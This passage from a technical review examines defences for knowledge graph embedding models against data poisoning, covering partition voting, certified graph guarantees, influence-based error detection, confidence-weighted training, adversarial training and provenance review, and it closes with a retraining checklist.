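A KGE model needs several facts about every entity, so dividing the graph among many models quickly ruins them. With 100 models, each would get about 2,700 of FB15k-237's training triples. Those triples would mention entities fewer than 5,500 times, so most of the graph's 14,541 entities would not appear in them. With ten models, an average entity would have about four facts in each model's share, roughly as few as it has in the whole of WN18RR. Ten models can tolerate at most five edits, even if they all agree.

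Keeping each entity's facts together would not solve the problem, because only one model would then learn much about Karl, and its training data would also include all the poisoned facts about him.

Rankings also complicate the vote. Levine and Feizi's arithmetic still applies if each model votes only for its top answer, but the votes may be scattered over thousands of entities. Counting the full rankings can invalidate the guarantee. Sharma and colleagues describe a study that combined KGE models by Borda voting, which gives an entity more points the higher a model ranks it. Suppose Joe's average rank across 100 models is 5 and Bob's is 50. With one point per place, Joe leads by 4,500 points. A single poisoned model that ranks Bob first and Joe last among 14,541 entities gives Bob 14,540 more points than Joe, enough to overturn the result.

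A safer rule would let each model cast one vote for every entity in its top ten. An edit could then take at most one vote from Joe and add at most one to each rival. If Joe had 60 votes and his tenth-strongest rival had 40, nine edits could not push him out of the combined top ten. The rule would still need models that can learn from their share of the graph. The study that used Borda voting aimed instead to reduce disagreement between models trained with different seeds and settings. Such models all learn from the same graph, so any poison in it reaches every one of them.

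### Guarantees for graphs

Researchers have proved some guarantees for graph neural networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that partition voting fails on common graph datasets because labels and links are too sparse to divide. Its method adds artificial links to each part, along with a model's predicted labels for unlabelled nodes. The paper reports much stronger guarantees against changed node labels and links, with good accuracy on clean data. A similar method might work for knowledge graphs, but the artificial facts would have to come from an unpoisoned model.

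*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) defends against an attacker who injects new nodes. The defender makes many randomised copies of the graph, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. The defence is guaranteed to hold, at a chosen confidence level, against a limited number of injected nodes and links. The method also works for a recommender system. This is the closest of these results to link prediction, since recommending a film amounts to predicting a link between a user and a film. But it protects against fake users, whereas attackers of KGE models usually add facts about existing entities. Training is also slow. At 15 minutes per model, a thousand copies of FB15k-237 would take more than ten days.

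Some certified results in work on poisoning don't guarantee robustness against poisoning. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), for example, calculates certificates for networks trained on graphs that an attacker has already poisoned. These certificates apply to further changes to the graph and don't limit the harm from the original poison.

For link prediction with KGE models, Sharma and colleagues list methods with certified guarantees as future work.

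### Finding errors by their influence

Defenders can find errors using the same estimates that help attackers choose facts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reasoned that a false fact is inconsistent with its neighbours, so it should support them less than true facts do. They chose 100 training facts, gave each a random false neighbour, and retrained DistMult. They used CRIAGE to find the neighbour with the lowest influence on each chosen fact. The table shows how often each method picked the false neighbour.

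| Method | Random subject and relation | Random subject only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Neighbour with the lowest score | 16% | 26% |
| Neighbour with the lowest influence | 42% | 55% |

CRIAGE found errors much more often than random guessing did, but the test was easy. Each chosen fact had exactly one error near it, and the random-guess rate implies only about five candidates. A real defender doesn't know where the errors are, and an average entity in FB15k-237 has 37 training facts to check.

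The errors were also random rather than designed to do damage. The method might catch some deliberate ones, because a false fact that lowers the score of a true neighbour has negative influence and would be treated as the most likely error. But attackers usually target predictions missing from the training graph, and a false fact that raises a decoy's score need not lower the score of any known fact.

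### Training that gives doubtful facts less weight

A defender who is unsure about a fact can keep it but reduce its effect. Sharma and colleagues describe several methods that multiply each fact's loss by a confidence C(t). With the margin loss from earlier, this gives

L = Σ C(t) · max(0, f(t′) − f(t) + 1)

A pair that would normally add 0.5 to the loss adds only 0.1 if the fact's confidence is 0.2, so the fact has one fifth of its usual effect on the vectors. In CKRL, an early method that weights facts by confidence, a fact's confidence rises or falls during training according to how well it fits the model. It also depends on whether other paths in the graph connect the same two entities. Another method, TransT, uses entity types and descriptions, so it would assign low confidence to a claim that a book was born somewhere.

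Other methods remove facts. NoiGAN trains one network to generate false facts and another to detect them. A reinforcement-learning method selects the facts to keep before training starts, with rewards for keeping plausible facts and for keeping many. It may discard true facts along with false ones.

Sharma and colleagues class all these methods as protection against accidental noise, and say that confidence scores work poorly against adversarial noise. We would expect this, because an attacker can add several facts that support each other, while random errors rarely support each other. Type checks would also miss a symmetry addition such as (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl), because its types are correct.

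Ensembles have a similar weakness. One method in the survey trains models on parts of the graph sampled by random walks and combines their scores. It was much more robust to added noise than single models were. But the sampled parts can overlap, so one false fact may end up in the training data of many models. Sharma and colleagues expect ensembles to have only a limited effect against attacks.

### Adversarial training

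Adversarial training trains a model on hostile examples paired with the correct answers. It suits evasion better than poisoning, because a poisoned fact enters the training set already marked as true. When Xi and colleagues trained on misleading queries with the right answers, ROAR's combined attack, which uses both poisoning and misleading queries, became less able to make the model return a chosen answer. The training helped much less when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. It could not help against poisoning alone, because the queries in that attack are normal.

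Yuxiao Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed the only defence against deliberate attacks in the survey. In their version of adversarial training, a generator proposes harmful triples and the model learns to tell them from true ones. To find false facts already in the graph, the method also trains models on different pieces of the graph around a target and compares their predictions. This resembles small-scale partition voting, but without the guarantee. Sharma and colleagues give no figures for the defence's success and don't say whether the attacker knew about it.

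### Source records, edit review and limits on queries

Some of the most practical defenses concern how facts get into the graph. None of the studies discussed here measures how well these defenses work against poisoning, but the attacks suggest why they might help.

A record of who added each fact, and when, lets a defender remove everything from a bad source at once. It also shows which facts depend on a single source. The Scorpius attack exploited this weakness by using one false abstract to promote a drug. Requiring two independent sources for each fact would stop that attack, but an attacker could publish twice, and the rule would also exclude many true facts about new drugs.

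Reviewers can't read every edit, so they should start with the ones that matter most, which are edits about entities with few facts and edits that create or remove the reverse of an important fact. A delay between an edit and the next training run gives other editors time to undo vandalism. Comparing the graph with an earlier copy is the simplest way to notice deletions.

Limiting what outsiders can learn from the model is less promising. Xi and colleagues describe how an attacker could copy part of a private graph through its query service by asking which entities are linked to a known one, then repeating the question for each answer. Query limits would slow this attack. Hiding the model's scores would help less, since some attacks need only the order of the scores and rule-based attacks need only the graph. If the graph is public, neither measure would prevent an attacker from training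 a surrogate model.

### A checklist for retraining

These steps are in the order in which a defender would take them.

| Step | Evidence against poisoning |
|---|---|
| 1. Save the last reviewed graph and list every triple added or deleted since then. | Untested, but it reveals deletions |
| 2. Record the source and date of each new fact, and wait before training on it. | Untested |
| 3. Reject facts that break type rules. | Untested as a defence; MaSS obeys such rules |
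| 4. Review edits about entities with few facts, and facts from a single source. | Untested, but attack results support it |
| 5. Score new facts with the previous model and send the least plausible to a reviewer. | A related filter weakened ROAR but cost much accuracy when it deleted facts automatically |
| 6. Give doubtful facts less weight in training. | Tested on random noise, not on designed attacks |
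| 7. After training, check the facts with the lowest influence on important known facts. | Found 42–55% of random errors in an easy test |
| 8. Train on the old and new graphs with several seeds, and investigate large changes in important rankings. | Untested as a defence; the same comparison is sound for measuring attacks |
| 9. Attack a copy of the graph with rule-based deletions and symmetry additions to find fragile predictions. | Both attacks work well on WN18RR, but this finds weaknesses without fixing them |
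| 10. If poison turns up, delete it and retrain from new random vectors. | Untested, but the old vectors would keep its effects |
| 11. Limit the number of queries if the graph is private. | Untested |
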